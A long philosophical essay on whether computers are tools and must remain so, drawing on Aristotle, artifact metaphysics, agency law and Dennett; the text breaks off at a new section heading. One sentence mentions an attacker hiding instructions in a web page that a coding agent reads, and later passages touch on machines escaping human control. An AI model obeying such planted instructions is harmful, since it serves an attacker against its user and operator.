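# Whether computers are tools, and whether they must remain so

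## The claim that computers are tools

A computer is a machine that processes information by carrying out instructions. People have used electronic computers since the 1940s, at first for calculation and later for nearly every kind of office work and communication. In ordinary speech, computers are tools, like hammers and typewriters, because people use them for their own ends. Some writers now dispute this classification because of recent artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which they describe as agents, meaning roughly things that select their actions to achieve goals. Others reply that a computer is only a tool and always will be.

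That reply combines two claims, that today's computers are tools and that any computer anyone could build must be a tool. A person can consistently accept the first and doubt the second. In 1950 every working electronic computer was too heavy for one person to carry, and anyone who concluded that computers must be heavy would have mistaken a fact about vacuum tubes for a fact about computing. Inferring the second claim from the first requires a further premise that explains why something true of present machines must hold for later ones. People rarely state that premise, and they do not all have the same one in mind.

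### Who makes the claim, and who denies it

University policies and course handbooks mostly present AI as a tool, a tutor or an assistant, according to Garvey (2026) in *Generative AI is not just a tool for learning*. In everyday use, the word "tool" suggests something passive. Tools have no desires and stay where we leave them, as Crul (2023) puts it in *The enduring tool metaphor in AI discourse*. Crul adds that hardly anyone thinks AI has much in common with a hammer, but people still call it a tool because the word is useful for asking what a technology is for.

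Much of the recent argument centers on a claim by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote in 2024 that AI "isn't a tool – it's an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute, calls this view erroneous. She identifies three framings of AI in public discussion, as competitor, collaborator or tool, and endorses only the tool framing. Harari's remark belongs to the competitor framing, which she says takes agency away from people and credits it to machines. She rejects the collaborator framing because genuine collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. She defines agency as acting with forethought and intention while monitoring and reflecting on one's own conduct, and says machines are "currently not capable" of this.

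The word "currently" limits Margaryan's claim. She supports the tool framing with a fact about present machines, a recommendation that AI "should remain firmly under human control", and the Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev's 1933 remark that technology has always been a means. None of these shows that a machine could never be an agent, and she does not quite claim that. Anyone citing her essay for this stronger claim would need to supply the missing premise.

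By contrast, van Biezen (2025) argues in *AI is not a Tool* that the picture of AI as an inert instrument no longer fits systems that select what people see on social media, trade on financial markets and help to diagnose disease. He blames the picture's persistence on a hidden assumption that making decisions requires consciousness. On this reasoning, computers are not conscious, so they cannot decide anything, and there is nothing to watch. He worries that people may hand over one decision after another without noticing. He also quotes the software developer Don Lim, whose reply to Harari is a clear example of the inference at issue. Lim calls present systems "tools created, monitored, and controlled by humans" and in his next sentence dismisses self-governing AI as closer to science fiction than reality, without giving an argument that connects the two claims.

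Margaryan and van Biezen disagree less than their titles suggest. Van Biezen uses "agency" to mean autonomous decision-making and sets aside whether AI systems have goals of their own. A trading algorithm easily meets his standard but not Margaryan's. Meeting his standard doesn't stop the algorithm from being a tool, since a bank still uses it to make money. Van Biezen does establish that "passive" is a poor description of many machines, but not the larger claim in his title. *An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), an article on AI and aesthetics, makes the similar point that questions about AI's role in art get different kinds of answer depending on whether one starts from the agent view or the tool view.

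### Three readings of "must"

"Computers must be tools" can mean at least three things.

On the inductive reading, every computer so far has been a tool, so later ones will be too. This inference relies on the unstated premise that later computers will resemble earlier ones in whatever respect made the earlier ones tools.

On the conceptual reading, a machine could not be anything but a tool, much as a bachelor could not be married. The missing premise here is that the idea of a machine, or of an artifact (an object made intentionally for a purpose), rules out agency. Crul traces this thought to Aristotle, for whom natural things have their purpose and source of movement in themselves, while made things get both from a maker. If the premise were true, no engineering result could refute the conclusion. But the premise needs an argument, since people breed and train guide dogs for a human purpose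 and the dogs still have goals.

The practical reading concerns what people do with machines, and it can be a forecast or a recommendation. The forecast is that people will keep machines as tools, which assumes that everyone able to build something else will choose not to or be prevented. The recommendation is that people should keep them as tools. It depends on a premise about values, and people may not follow it even if it is sound. A post introducing the book of the same name, *The AI Paradox* (2026), takes the practical reading, arguing that people create, deploy and govern AI, so its future is "a matter of choice". Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe how such a choice might work. They define autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they treat it as a setting separate from capability.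 A developer can require a very capable system to consult the user before each action, and can also remove that requirement.

The practical and conceptual readings are hard to reconcile. Someone who urges us to keep machines as tools seems to grant that they could become something else, whereas a conceptual truth, such as that triangles have three sides, needs no protection. A writer like Margaryan could reply that a machine can be out of control without being an agent, as a driverless lorry rolling downhill is. But then her recommendation is about control and does not settle what machines can be.

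### From programs to AI agents

To test the inductive reading one has to know how the newer machines differ from the older ones.

A conventional program is a list of instructions that a person has written, such as "if the balance is below zero, charge a fee." When such a program does something odd, a programmer can usually find the line that caused it.

A language model also runs on ordinary computer hardware, but nobody writes the rules that turn its input into its output. Engineers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They feed it text and have it predict what comes next. After each prediction, an automatic procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved it. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any passage sensibly. The engineers then train it further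 by rewarding answers that people prefer or that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. Although they know the training procedure exactly, they only partly understand the resulting function.

A chatbot is a language model behind a chat window. The user types a message, the model replies, and nothing else happens until the next message.

Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a model run in a loop with software that it can operate, usually with some form of memory. The model receives a task and a description of the available software, such as a web browser and a file system, and produces a command. Surrounding code executes the command and returns the result to the model, which produces another command. The loop continues until the task is finished or some limit stops it. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines AI agents as systems that perceive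 and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals. Whether a product that fits this description is also an agent in the philosopher's sense is a separate question.

Some of these systems start work without a message from a user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes an agent that is inactive most of the time. When an event occurs, such as a timer running out or another program sending a notice, it goes into an inbox, and a background program picks it up and starts a run. The agent does its work, saves a record for next time and stops. The cycle can repeat indefinitely, and the agent acts without direct supervision.

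By late 2026 such agents are consumer products. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots can also sign in to websites and that a separate feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval. Agents also do technical work, with uneven results. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail 75% of complex coding tasks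 involving inference, the running of trained models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly.

### Testing the inductive argument

Before steamships, every vessel that crossed an ocean relied on wind, oars or currents. A shipowner in 1780 had thousands of voyages to support the rule that a becalmed ship makes little progress. This was excellent evidence about sailing ships, but no number of voyages under sail could show that the rule would hold for a ship with an engine, because an engine removes the dependence on wind that made the rule true.

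The argument from past computers has the same weak point. Older computers were plausibly tools because a person started each job, a programmer had laid down the steps, and a person decided what to do with the result. A spreadsheet fits this description much better than an always-on agent does. A timer may start the agent's job, training has shaped the steps, and the agent acts on some results itself, although a dot still needs approval before it asks for the refund. These differences do not prove that the agent has stopped being a tool, but they mean we can infer little about it from the long record of spreadsheets working as tools.

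A defender can strengthen the argument by pointing to the variety of machines in the record. Looms, steam engines and telephones have little in common, yet all of them ended up as things that people use. Berdyaev's "always" has also held for another ninety years. A pattern that holds across varied cases does deserve more trust than one drawn from similar cases, but the cases have to vary in the respect that matters. Between the loom and the telephone, machines changed in power, speed and reach, but hardly any of them compared possible actions by their likely effects and took the one that came out best. Machines that do something of the kind, such as chess programs, are recent, and most have had a very small world to act in, so the record offers little evidence about machines with this feature.

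The same history also contains a pattern that suggests the opposite. A hand loom needs a weaver at every pass of the shuttle, a power loom needs someone to mind it, and an automatic heating system can run for months unattended. Crul observes that tools become more autonomous as technology advances. If that trend continues, some machines will eventually need no direction. Neither extrapolation deserves much confidence by itself. Choosing between them requires knowing which features make a thing a tool, and the appeal to experience was meant to avoid that question.

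A person who knows nothing about how an unfamiliar machine works can still reasonably guess that it is a tool. That guess becomes less useful as they learn what the machine does.

### Seven test items

Proposed definitions of "tool" and "agent" are easy to get wrong, so it helps to test each one on the same set of familiar cases.

- A hammer. It does nothing until someone swings it, and it fits the everyday picture of a tool completely.
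- A thermostat, which measures the temperature of a room and turns the heating on when the reading falls below a set point. It works with nobody in the house, but switching on and switching off are all it can do.
- A guide dog. A blind person uses it to get about. Trainers also teach it to refuse a command that would take its handler into traffic, and it wants its dinner.
- A chess program of the traditional kind. It works through possible moves and replies, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best score it can secure against good replies. It has no dealings with anything beyond the game.
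- A route planner. This too searches among possibilities for the best one, but it displays the answer and leaves the driving to the driver. After a wrong turn it calculates again.
- A chatbot, in the sense described above: a trained language model that answers messages and does nothing between them.
- A coding agent that works for hours unattended. Someone describes the software they want; the agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and revises.

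The coding agent is the most contested of the seven. Programmers report leaving such agents to run for hours or even days, but Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, thinks reliable work at that length is highly improbable. Where he was reasonably sure that nobody had stepped in, he found that the agent had not done the work reliably. Mutation testing, in which a tester plants small faults in a program to see whether its checks catch them, usually pointed to a high chance that the code was broken without its owner realising. Gorman's complaint is about the quality of the work, whereas the coding agent is on the list because it selects its next step with nobody directing it, which it does even when its code is faulty.

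## What makes something a tool, and whether it can stop being one

Someone picks up a stone on a beach, cracks a walnut with it and drops it. The stone briefly serves as a hammer, although nobody made it for any purpose. The stone is a useful addition to the seven test items because definitions of "tool" that all include hammers differ on whether it counts.

### Maker, use and extension

One way to define a tool is by its maker's purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as an object that someone intentionally made for a purpose by modifying some material. Wood shavings don't qualify, because the carver did not intend to make them. Neither does a stick thrown for a dog, because nobody has modified it. A tool would then be an artifact whose maker meant people to get something done with it, which excludes portraits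 and birthday cakes.

The six manufactured items on the list pass easily, and the hammer passes even if it never leaves its packaging. The guide dog is harder to classify. Nobody manufactures dogs, but people bred its ancestors and trained it, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber counts domesticated animals as biological artifacts. The stone fails. But if the walker keeps cracking nuts with it, each blow chips it a little until it eventually becomes round, and nobody could say which blow turned it into a tool. The philosopher Randall Dipert avoids this difficulty by calling the found stone an instrument and a stone shaped for hammering a tool. He calls a claw hammer an artifact, because its maker also meant people to recognise it as a tool. The scheme is tidy, but the walker can crack nuts just as well with Dipert's instrument as with his tool.

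Another approach defines a tool as whatever someone uses as a means to an end of their own, regardless of its maker. The stone was a tool only while someone was cracking the walnut with it. All seven items on the list qualify whenever someone is using them. The definition's drawback is its breadth, since it also covers the table edge that opens a bottle and the tall stranger whom a shopper asks to reach the top shelf.

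Under the narrower extension definition, a tool extends its user's own action, adding reach, force or precision while the user directs it throughout. A carpenter drives nails with a hammer, and a blind person feels the kerb through a cane. The definition explains why hammers and pencils seem such good examples of tools, but it fits other cases awkwardly. A householder sets the thermostat to 19 degrees in October, and it may run without further direction until spring. A chess program extends a player's thinking when she checks her analysis with it, but hardly does so when it is her opponent. Unlike a cane, a guide dog can steer its handler around a hole in the pavement that the handler doesn't know about.

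| | Made for people to use | Someone uses it as a means | Extends the user's own action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found stone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hammer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only when someone sets it |
| Guide dog | Arguably, through breeding and training | Yes | In part |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | For analysis, but not as an opponent |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | For the planning |
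| Chatbot | Yes | Yes | Depends on the conversation |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes | Little, once the instructions are written |

The most useful definition of "tool" is the broad one, something that someone uses as a means to their own end. What the maker intended and how closely the user directs the work are best treated as separate questions. The broad definition covers the stone, and it matches what people usually mean when they say that computers are tools because we use them.

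It also makes being a tool a relation between a thing, a user and a use, so one thing can be a tool for several people at once. A programmer uses a coding agent to get software written, while the company that runs the agent uses it to earn subscription fees. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads may use it too, for something neither the programmer nor the company wants.

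### Whether anyone can wield a language model

In October 2026, two programmers argued over something close to the extension definition. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, published *"AI" is Not a Tool* on 11 October. Huahai (2026) disagreed the next day in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*. According to Huahai, Hickey argues that language models are automation, not tools, because people cannot wield them. In Hickey's view, using one lacks the intention, feedback, direction and expertise that go into using a tool. Hickey also worries about what people lose by handing work over, for instance when they accept a summary instead of reading the paper.

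Huahai grants that outsourcing can cost people chances to learn, and that a language model's unpredictability is a real limitation. But he thinks predictability and reliability are standards for judging tools, so a thing can do badly on them and still be a tool. He also denies that automation and tools are separate categories. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run, does a great deal of work without supervision, and a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. People still wield both, he says, by specifying inputs, examining results and deciding what to do next. A programmer wields a language model in the same way when they ask it to explain some code, challenge the explanation, test a proposed change and reject it.

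He is right about the compiler. If automatic operation disqualified a thing from being a tool, thermostats and most of what people call software tools would not count as tools. His example of the programmer is also a fair answer to the claim that nobody brings skill or direction to a chatbot.

This answer works less well for the coding agent. Someone who sends a plank and a drawing to a sawmill has not sawn anything, even if she measures the boards when they come back and complains about one. Hickey's word "wield" captures a real difference between that customer and a person using a saw, and the user of an unattended coding agent is much closer to the customer.

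Huahai's own criterion would also count some people as tools, which he might not want. A magazine editor tells a freelance writer what she wants, reads the draft and decides whether to send it back. She specifies inputs, examines results and decides what comes next, so the writer would count as her tool despite plainly being an agent. Huahai separately objects to describing software with phrases such as "go rogue" and "conspire", because they make it sound like an independent being. That may be a good objection, but his argument that language models are tools doesn't support it. Hickey's conclusion doesn't support the view that language models are agents either, since a thermostat is also automation.

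### Aristotle's living tools

The editor and the writer illustrate Aristotle's point that a person can be a tool. In the *Politics* (book I, chapter 4), he divides tools into lifeless and living ones. A ship's helmsman, for example, has a lifeless tool in the rudder and a living one in the lookout, because an assistant in any craft counts as a kind of tool. Aristotle calls the slave a living possession in the same chapter and a living tool in the *Nicomachean Ethics*.

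He then imagines that every tool could do its own job, either on command or by seeing in advance what to do. If shuttles wove and picks played the lyre by themselves, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. He compares such tools to the statues of Daedalus and the self-moving tripods of the god Hephaestus in Greek legend. People sometimes read the passage as a prophecy of automation. Aristotle still treats the shuttle as a tool, and does not suggest that it would stop being one by moving itself, or even by anticipating what its owner wants, which is roughly what OpenAI's dot does when it detects that a television has become cheaper.

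An agent, in a plain sense, chooses its actions for the sake of goals and would choose differently if it registered that those actions had different effects. Stronger definitions add further conditions. The lookout on Aristotle's ship is an agent in the plain sense, because he scans the water to spot rocks and would look elsewhere if he learned that the danger lay elsewhere. The helmsman still uses him as a means. Enslaved people planned escapes, organised revolts and saved money to buy their freedom. They met any reasonable standard of agency even though their owners used them as tools.

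Aristotle would have disagreed with part of this, because he thought that some people were slaves by nature, with enough reason to follow instructions but no capacity to deliberate. He was wrong about these people, and even on his own account a slave has to understand a task and find a way to do it, or there would be no point in giving the order.

The guide dog makes the same point without the moral horror, since its handler relies on it as a means of getting about and it still has goals of its own. So a thing can be a tool and an agent at the same time, and this argument is invalid:

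- This machine is a tool.
- Therefore this machine is not an agent.

The argument needs another premise to be valid. "Nobody uses agents as tools" would make it valid, but that premise is false. One could instead stipulate that "tool" applies only to things that are not agents. The argument would then be valid but useless as a reply to anyone in doubt, because we would have to find out whether the machine was an agent before we could call it a tool. A third possible premise is that a machine's goals always belong to its maker, but that is a substantive claim that needs its own argument.

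The slave owner's mistake was to treat a person as a tool and nothing more. A critic might say the mistake was to call a person a tool at all, because the slave was never really one. This objection has some merit, but Immanuel Kant's rule was that we should never treat people *merely* as means. Customers use bakers as a means of getting bread and do them no wrong, provided they also treat them as people with purposes of their own.

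People who say that a computer is "just a tool" add the same qualification. "Just" means that the computer is nothing besides a tool, and the fact that we use it doesn't show that it is nothing else.

### Role and kind

People, animals and objects can stop being used as tools without becoming something else. Epictetus was a slave in Rome before he became free and taught philosophy, and he was the same man throughout. Guide dogs usually retire after some years of work, and many live on as pets. The walker's stone is back on the beach, slightly chipped.

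Philosophers distinguish roles from kinds by asking whether a thing could lose a property and still exist. Being a student is a role, because a person who graduates still exists. An oak cannot stop being an oak and continue to exist as something else, so being an oak is a kind. If someone saws it into planks, the tree is gone and only the planks remain.

By this test, being a tool in the broad sense is a role. Aristotle comes close to saying so when he remarks that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. The remark implies that "slave" describes the position of someone who is, more basically, something else.

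A thing can therefore easily stop being a tool, and we learn little when it does. A coding agent that sits forgotten on a disk has lost that role, just as the stone did, but nobody would think it had become an agent. A machine could also become an agent and remain a tool, if it went on writing its owner's software. People who ask whether AI has "stopped being a tool" often have a further possibility in mind, that a machine might no longer serve anybody's ends because nobody can direct it. That would be a loss of control, which can happen with a machine that has no goals, as with the driverless lorry.

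### Function as part of what an artifact is

A defender of the tool view can reply that computers shouldn't be compared to stones, dogs and people, because those could exist without anyone having a use for them, whereas a computer exists only because somebody wanted a device for a purpose. Perhaps the purpose of a made thing is part of what makes it the kind of thing it is.

This view is called function essentialism. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker defended a version of it in *The Metaphysics of Everyday Life* (2007). Her starting point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that when a thing of one basic kind enters suitable circumstances, a new thing of another basic kind can come into existence, with new powers. A piece of metal becomes part of the story of a stop sign, but the stop sign is not just the metal. Applied to computers, the argument runs like this:

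1. A person who makes an artifact brings a new thing into existence. A clockmaker adds a clock to the world and does not merely rearrange some brass.
2. What makes the new thing a clock is the function that its maker intended. Sundials, water clocks and quartz watches have little else in common.
3. A thing cannot leave its basic kind and still exist.
4. So an artifact cannot lose its intended function and still exist.
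5. The makers of computers intend them to serve people's ends.
6. So a computer is a tool for as long as it exists.

The premise about clocks is stronger than it may look. A stopped clock is still a clock, though a bad one, and we can call it bad only because its job is still to tell the time. If we defined things solely by their current use, we would struggle to explain what is wrong with a stopped clock that somebody keeps as an ornament.

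Some philosophers reject the argument at its first step. Peter van Inwagen holds that people who bake cookies bring nothing new into existence and only move smaller things around. If he is right, there are no artifacts, so no artifact has an essential function. But his view also implies that there are no hammers, so it is not much use to someone who wants to dispute only the conclusion about computers.

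Repurposed artifacts pose a more specific problem for function essentialists. Engineers designed graphics chips to draw video games, and other people found that the same chips were good for training neural networks. A chip did not stop existing when someone moved it from a games machine to a research laboratory. A function essentialist can reply in two ways. She can say that the chip keeps its original function and has only acquired a new use, as a church converted into flats might still be a church in some sense. In that case the essential function is a fact about the chip's history, and we learn rather little from it about what the chip does now. Or she can say that a new artifact came into existence when people adopted the chip for a new purpose. Then something physically indistinguishable from the old tool can belong to a new kind simply because people's intentions changed. If someone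 converted a computer into an agent, this second reply would imply that the tool had ended and an agent had taken its place, which would not reassure anyone worried about machines becoming agents.

Malfunctions provided the best evidence for function essentialism, but they also limit what it can prove. A car's brake is still a brake after it fails, but the driver can't rely on it to stop the car, because its intended function determines only what it ought to do. Similarly, if a company builds a machine to serve its customers and the machine starts to pursue some goal of its own, a function essentialist can insist that it is still a tool, though a malfunctioning one. But calling it a tool then implies nothing about how it behaves.

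The example matters for trained systems because engineers only partly understand what training has produced. The standard definition of an artifact excludes unintended by-products, such as the carver's shavings, which the philosopher Risto Hilpinen calls "residue". A language model as a whole is certainly an artifact. But if training left it with a tendency that nobody intended, that tendency would be closer to residue than to a function, and we could not rule it out by looking at the maker's purpose.

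The conclusion that a computer is a tool for as long as it exists does not rule out agency either. Even if a guide dog were a tool by nature, it would still want things, such as food.

The argument's weakest step is the fifth, which the tool view most depends on. It concerns what makers of computers intend, and they need not all intend the same thing. Suppose a laboratory sets out to build an artificial animal that looks after itself in a forest and that nobody uses for anything. Whether the laboratory could succeed depends on facts about machines, which a theory of artifacts cannot settle. But if it did succeed, and function essentialism is true, the machine would by its nature not be a tool. So the doctrine could be right about every computer in the world today and still give no reason to think that every computer anyone could build must be a tool.

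### A formal version

The disagreement over kinds shows up clearly when someone writes the assumptions down as logic. Troquard, in *A formal theory for conceptualizing artefacts and tool manipulations*, does this for tools and the things people do with them. Three of his axioms matter here:

- TOL(t) → ART(t): every tool is an artefact.
- ART(t) → AGT(t): every artefact is an agent.
- ART(t) → ¬NAT(t): no artefact is a natural agent, where natural agents are entities capable of autonomous choices.

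Together, the axioms imply that every tool is an agent, even a stapler, but Troquard's sense of "agent" is very thin. It covers anything that brings about a state of affairs, on purpose or not. He writes E<sub>t</sub>φ for "t brings it about that φ" and A<sub>t</sub>φ for "t tries to bring it about that φ". For a stapler, φ could be that the sheets of paper are joined. The function that people attribute to the stapler corresponds to A<sub>t</sub>φ, and the function it actually performs corresponds to E<sub>t</sub>φ. Because anything t brings about is the case, E<sub>t</sub>φ implies φ, but A<sub>t</sub>φ does not. A jammed stapler therefore still "tries", in this technical sense, to join the sheets even though they stay loose, just as the stopped clock still "tries" to tell the time.

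The axioms also imply that no natural agent is a tool, so the lookout and the guide dog would not be tools. Troquard assumes this in his classification of objects, so it is not evidence against the examples. Someone who prefers Aristotle's usage can drop the axiom and allow natural agents to be tools.

Troquard's account of change over time bears more directly on whether being an artefact is a role or a kind. He adopts the axiom ART(a) → ⊤ S ¬ART(a), in which S means "since" and ⊤ is always true. If something is an artefact now, there was an earlier moment when it was not. An object becomes an artefact when somebody gives it a function, and it remains the same object. Troquard therefore calls being an artefact "anti-rigid", and it behaves like a role. He also describes a rival approach in which selecting an object for a purpose creates a second object, the artefact, which is an artefact for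 as long as it exists. That approach treats being an artefact as a kind, much as Baker does.

Both systems can describe the same stone and the same walnut. The choice between them is partly a matter of convenience, and it would be odd if the future behaviour of computers depended on it. Even the anti-rigidity axiom guarantees only that a present artefact was once not an artefact, and leaves open what it may become.

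### How the law classifies programs

American law explicitly addresses the status of computer programs in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. Comment e to section 1.04, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), states that a program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" as the common law defines those terms. It continues, "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

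In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. An estate agent or a company's buyer, for example, can sign a contract that binds the principal. Under the Restatement, only a person can be a legal agent, and "person" includes companies and governments because they can hold rights and owe obligations.

Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as the Restatement's reporter, or principal drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* why it excludes programs. She describes an "electronic agent" as a program that enters into transactions once somebody has launched it. Because it cannot hold rights or owe duties, the law groups it with the typewriter, the calculator and the fax machine. She points out that the official commentary to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, also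 calls such a program the tool of the person who uses it, even though it can act without that person's further intervention.

None of this depends on whether the program has goals, as the Restatement's treatment of animals shows. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* describes a case, cited in the Restatement's notes, in which a dog counted as an instrumentality because a robber had used it as a dangerous weapon. The same notes quote the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that animals have purposes and desires in a strong, original sense, so that a cat stalking a bird really is stalking it, whatever an observer may think. Under these notes, a dog can be an agent in Taylor's sense and still be an instrumentality in law.

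Whether a program is classified as a tool can affect who is liable when something goes wrong. Suppose a delivery driver abandons his round to visit a friend across town and hits a cyclist on the way. Lawyers call this a frolic, and the employer may escape liability because the driver was on his own business. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable. Even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the consequences for the user under agency law are the same as if any other equipment had failed. Whether the user must pay still depends on the ordinary rules of contract and negligence, but the user cannot escape liability by arguing that the program was acting on its own.

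Air Canada tried something similar before a tribunal in British Columbia. Its chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. A company facing a liability claim can have good commercial reasons to call its product an agent rather than a tool.

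The words "at present" limit the Restatement's position to the programs of its time. Powell, writing around 2020, argues that they leave room for programs to become legal persons later, and he favours that step. He says the Restatement was written with automated programs in mind, which respond to situations their designers foresaw, whereas newer autonomous systems also handle situations that nobody foresaw. He cites an article, on which the Restatement relies, that gives four reasons why a programmed machine cannot be a legal agent: it owes no duties, nobody can sue it, it has no will of its own because it only follows its programming, and it has no interests. A legislature could remove the first two reasons without any change to the machine, while the last two depend on what the machine is like and might be false of a different one.

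Powell also discusses the law professor Shawn Bayern's proposal for getting around the problem. Some American states have flexible rules about limited liability companies, and a founder might be able to set up a company with no human members and put software in charge of its decisions. The company would be a legal person, and the software would act through it. A legislature could prevent this by amending the rules, but until then even a very simple program could act through such a company. This shows that legal personality has little to do with what a program can do.

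Most legal scholars who wrote about AI agents in 2025 and 2026 left the Restatement's classification in place and argued about what else the law should do. Kolt describes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law. He uses agency law to analyse the problems they create, and in the published version of his article, Kolt (2026), he warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and monitoring, may not work on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Herbosch (2025) reports in *Liability for AI Agents* that scholars increasingly doubt whether rules designed for human agency and predictable causes are adequate for harm caused by AI.

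Desai and Riedl defend the tool classification most firmly. They write that computer scientists' "agents" are tools or instruments that augment our capacity, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality. In an earlier article, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) add that a human agent agrees to be under the principal's control and software does not. Their practical worry is that treating software as a person would shield companies from liability. That is a good reason for the law to keep the word "instrumentality", but it would still be a good reason if the software had goals. It is therefore not evidence for their statement that "software lacks agency", which in the philosopher's sense is a claim about the machines themselves.

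It is also hard to say who "the persons who use them" are. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on whether AI systems can be legal agents, points out that an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the one that runs it, the developer who built a product around it, the suppliers of its data and software, and the person typing the request. Agency law is built around one principal and one agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, likewise finds that the law cannot adequately deal with "shadow principals", though she would rebuild agency law to cope with them rather than abandon it. Calling the system a tool does not remove the problem, because if being a tool is a relation to a user, a court still has to decide whose tool the system was when it did the damage.

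According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Daniel Gervais and John Nay describe AI systems as "phantom agents" that initiate actions and pursue goals in practice. They argue that understanding intent functionally resolves the legal puzzle about machine autonomy. Courts already infer a defendant's intent from conduct, and they attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. A court that accepted this argument could find that a program intended a result without deciding anything about its inner life. It could also still classify the program as an instrumentality, as the Restatement does with a dog that has purposes of its own.

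## What makes something an agent

Deciding whether computers are *only* tools requires asking whether they have goals, a question a court can leave open when it settles who pays for a program's mistake. Answering it requires a definition of "agent", and philosophers and engineers have proposed dozens. Almost all the definitions include people and exclude hammers, but they disagree about most things in between.

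### Sensing and acting

The least demanding definition in wide use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence. They define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or a screen. A thermostat qualifies because it has a thermometer and a switch. Everything else on the list of test items also qualifies, except the hammer. The chess program takes in the opponent's move and puts out its own, and the chatbot takes in text and produces text in reply.

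Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that this definition excludes little. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, every program is an agent, even a payroll program. They proposed a narrower definition, in which an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects what it will sense later. The payroll program fails because its output doesn't normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops. A spell checker run on a finished letter fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects the letter as someone types might pass. The thermostat still passes, since turning on the heating raises the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accepted this as a strange result of an extreme case.

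Russell and Norvig could accept a thermostat as an agent, because they described the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization". That is reasonable for engineers who want one vocabulary for robots and trading software. But calling a computer an agent in this sense means little more than that it has inputs and outputs, which no defender of the tool view denies.

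### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked for more in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later work. We can predict what a thing will do from physics, or from its design, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. We can also predict it by asking what the thing wants and believes, and what it would be rational for it to do given both. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance. An intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" by it, in a phrase List quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025).

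The strategy is useful for predicting what the traditional chess program will do. A player who leaves her queen undefended can assume that the program wants to win and can see the queen, and so predict that it will take her queen, without knowing anything about the code. The strategy also works, in a narrow way, for the route planner, which we expect to avoid a bridge that it "knows" is closed. It works for the coding agent too, which we expect to investigate a failed test because it wants the test to pass. Saying that a hammer wants to lie still gains us nothing, because we already knew that it would lie still.

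The chatbot is a harder case. Within one conversation, we can often predict its answers by supposing that it wants to help. But List reports the worry that a language model may answer inconsistently when the user or the wording changes, and beliefs that change in this way are hard to use for prediction.

Dennett allowed that we can also take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, saying that it closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. Jonathan Bennett's reply, *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, explains why this adds little. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues. Saying that it wants food shows what these movements have in common, which physiology alone wouldn't. A simple mechanical explanation already covers all the thermostat's switchings, so saying that it wants warmth reveals no further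 connection between them.

The main objection to Dennett's test is that it describes our predictions and not the system. Someone who could calculate the path of every molecule in a guide dog would not need the intentional stance, but the dog would still want food. Dennett replied that this person would be missing a real pattern in the dog's behaviour. In *True Believers* he wanted to keep something of two views of belief. One likens having a belief to having a virus, an objective internal matter about which observers can make educated guesses. The other likens it to having talent or style, which is partly a matter of interpretation.

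List treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. This is a sensible repair to Dennett's test, but it weakens part of the test's appeal, which was that we could apply it without looking inside the machine. If the test supplies only evidence, what is inside may matter after all.

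### Acting from beliefs and desires

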